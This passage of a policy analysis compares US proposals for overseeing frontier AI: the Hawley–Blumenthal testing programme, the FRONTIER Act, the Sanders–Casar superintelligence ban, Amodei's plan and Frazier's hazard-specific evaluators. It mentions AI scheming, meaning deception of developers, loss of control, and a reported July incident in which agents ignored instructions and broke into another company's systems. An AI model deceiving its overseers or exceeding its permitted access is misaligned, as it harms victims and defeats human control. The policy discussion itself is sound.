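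The programme would collect data on how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". These incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", meaning a system's attempts to deceive the people who design or operate it. They also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets".

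This mandate is enumerated in form but excludes very little. Its definition of loss of control includes any case in which a system deviates from rules that its designers or operators set. Read literally, that covers a shop's chatbot that offers a refund its instructions forbid. The two bills treat the three events very differently.

| Event | Reportable under the FRONTIER Act? | Grounds for a FRONTIER Act emergency order? | On the Hawley–Blumenthal list? |
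|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company's systems | Probably, as loss of control | Only if a catastrophe is impending | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer without causing harm | Only if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Unlikely | Yes, as scheming |
| A million small frauds | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps, if the model broke its developer's rules |

The bill uses this wide list only to define what the Energy Department studies. Such breadth would be alarming if the department could punish companies for everything on the list. A developer must take part in the tests, but the bill doesn't stop it from releasing a model that does badly in them. The main result would be information for Congress, including a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and an update every year. The breadth is still a drawback, because testers who know about weapons and computer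 security will probably neglect labour markets.

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An end date suits a programme like this fairly well, because legislators could judge it by the evidence it had produced, without having to guess how many disasters it had prevented.

The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, with a higher or lower threshold, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect. The president would normally have to sign that resolution, so it would be about as hard to pass as any other law. The secretary's proposal would at least give Congress something specific to vote on. The FRONTIER Act's threshold would be much easier to change, but only to reduce oversight.

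### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but the bill would still need the signature of President Donald Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight.

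The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to an early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

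Delay would have the opposite effect here to its effect under the FRONTIER Act. If Congress underfunded the new department, the pause would continue, so AI companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a well-staffed regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that if developers may release their models when the government misses a testing deadline, a testing requirement is only as strong as the testers' capacity. But a pause that depends on staffing could also let a president stop AI development altogether by leaving posts empty.

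The department would have one main purpose, but the bill defines its subject very broadly. The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It names six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack into computers. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to do both, and concludes that the bill would outlaw models the leading companies already have.

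That seems right going by the sponsors' description, and some supporters may want that result. But the list then does little to separate the most dangerous systems from the rest. The ban on precursors would have made OpenAI's July agents illegal before they attacked anybody.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. It might attract Republicans, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement clearly. Reason points out that the existing bill uses the term once without defining it. Nearly every leading developer now uses AI in its research, so a ban would have to specify how much AI assistance is allowed.

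### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a less drastic plan in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan is a proposal for legislation, not a bill.

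It is stricter than the framework Anthropic published in June. In that framework, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety testing and let the government block or delay dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would cover developers of models above 10²⁵ operations if they had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The framework named four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent to the last. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said each developer should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

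David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable in principle, since large companies can often afford rules that hurt smaller rivals. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 10% of a company's revenue at $500 million a year, but 0.1% at $50 billion.

Several parts of Amodei's proposals don't fit that charge well. The June thresholds would exempt most start-ups. The waiting period would most hurt whichever company was ahead by giving its rivals time to catch up, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Blocking risky training could also cost Anthropic a great deal. None of this proves good motives, and Anthropic might still gain if its safety practices became the model for everyone else's.

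OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but their support doesn't settle the charge of capture either, because competitors can gain together from rules that keep newcomers out, as American railroads and trucking companies did. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks would have to show that the plan moved policy away from the public interest, and it hasn't moved policy yet. The charge would be much easier to test against a finished bill, which would show who chose the evaluators, who paid them and which companies were exempt.

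### Separate evaluators for separate hazards

Some AI companies and legislators want an AI equivalent of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can expel them from the industry, under the SEC's supervision. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, draws on the history of American stockbroking to warn against simply copying FINRA.

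Congress gave stock exchanges a lot of freedom to govern themselves in 1934. William O. Douglas, the SEC chairman who defended open-ended laws, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Congress later extended the same approach to trading outside the exchanges, which led to FINRA's predecessor. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC a more active role, which Frazier describes as "standing in the room". The SEC could now review more of the private bodies' rules and penalties, change their rules and enforce the law directly.

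Frazier accepts that some of this was justified, since expulsion can end a broker's business. Courts have also been wary of private bodies with that much power. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. But each layer of federal review makes a private regulator slower and more like the government agency it was supposed to improve on. Frazier expects the same thing to happen to a single private body that could test AI models, judge disputes and block releases.

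He would divide the work by hazard. One group of private evaluators might test for cyber risks, supervised by CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and another might test for biological risks, supervised by the Department of Health and Human Services. Each supervising agency would already know the subject. CAISI would decide which models were powerful enough to need testing and set a minimum standard for every evaluator. Either only a federal agency could impose penalties or block a release, or an evaluator could do so but its decision would take effect only after prompt federal review.

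The history supports the last part of this plan better than the rest. The SEC's role grew because private bodies had performed badly and could put companies out of business. It is not clear that covering too many subjects was also a cause. An evaluator confined to biological risks would face the same demands for federal review if it could stop a product worth billions of dollars. Dividing the work among evaluators could still make each one more expert, and would let Congress compare their performance. Frazier wants a common minimum because companies might seek out the most lenient evaluator. CISA's ability to supervise is also doubtful because it has lost about a third of its staff.

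### Hazards without an owner

Frazier mentions loss of control as a real risk but doesn't assign it to any agency. In a case like the July break-in, a cyber evaluator could find out how well OpenAI's agents hacked but might not ask why they ignored their instructions. That tendency could also cause an accident unrelated to hacking. CAISI seems the natural agency to handle this risk, since Frazier gives it the questions that don't fit any one field, but he describes those questions as mainly technical thresholds and minimum standards.

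Manipulation, which Europe's code of practice requires developers to assess as a risk, is another hard case. Suppose tests showed that a new model could persuade large numbers of people to act against their own interests. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could do very little unless the persuasion was likely to lead to one of the listed disasters. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could report the finding to Congress, perhaps as a threat to civil liberties. Sanders and Casar's department would have the strongest powers, but it would first have to show that the ability could lead to superintelligence or help to disempower humanity. Under Frazier's plan, CISA would be an obvious supervisor because it has worked on online falsehoods, but the political damage from that work would give it good reason to refuse.
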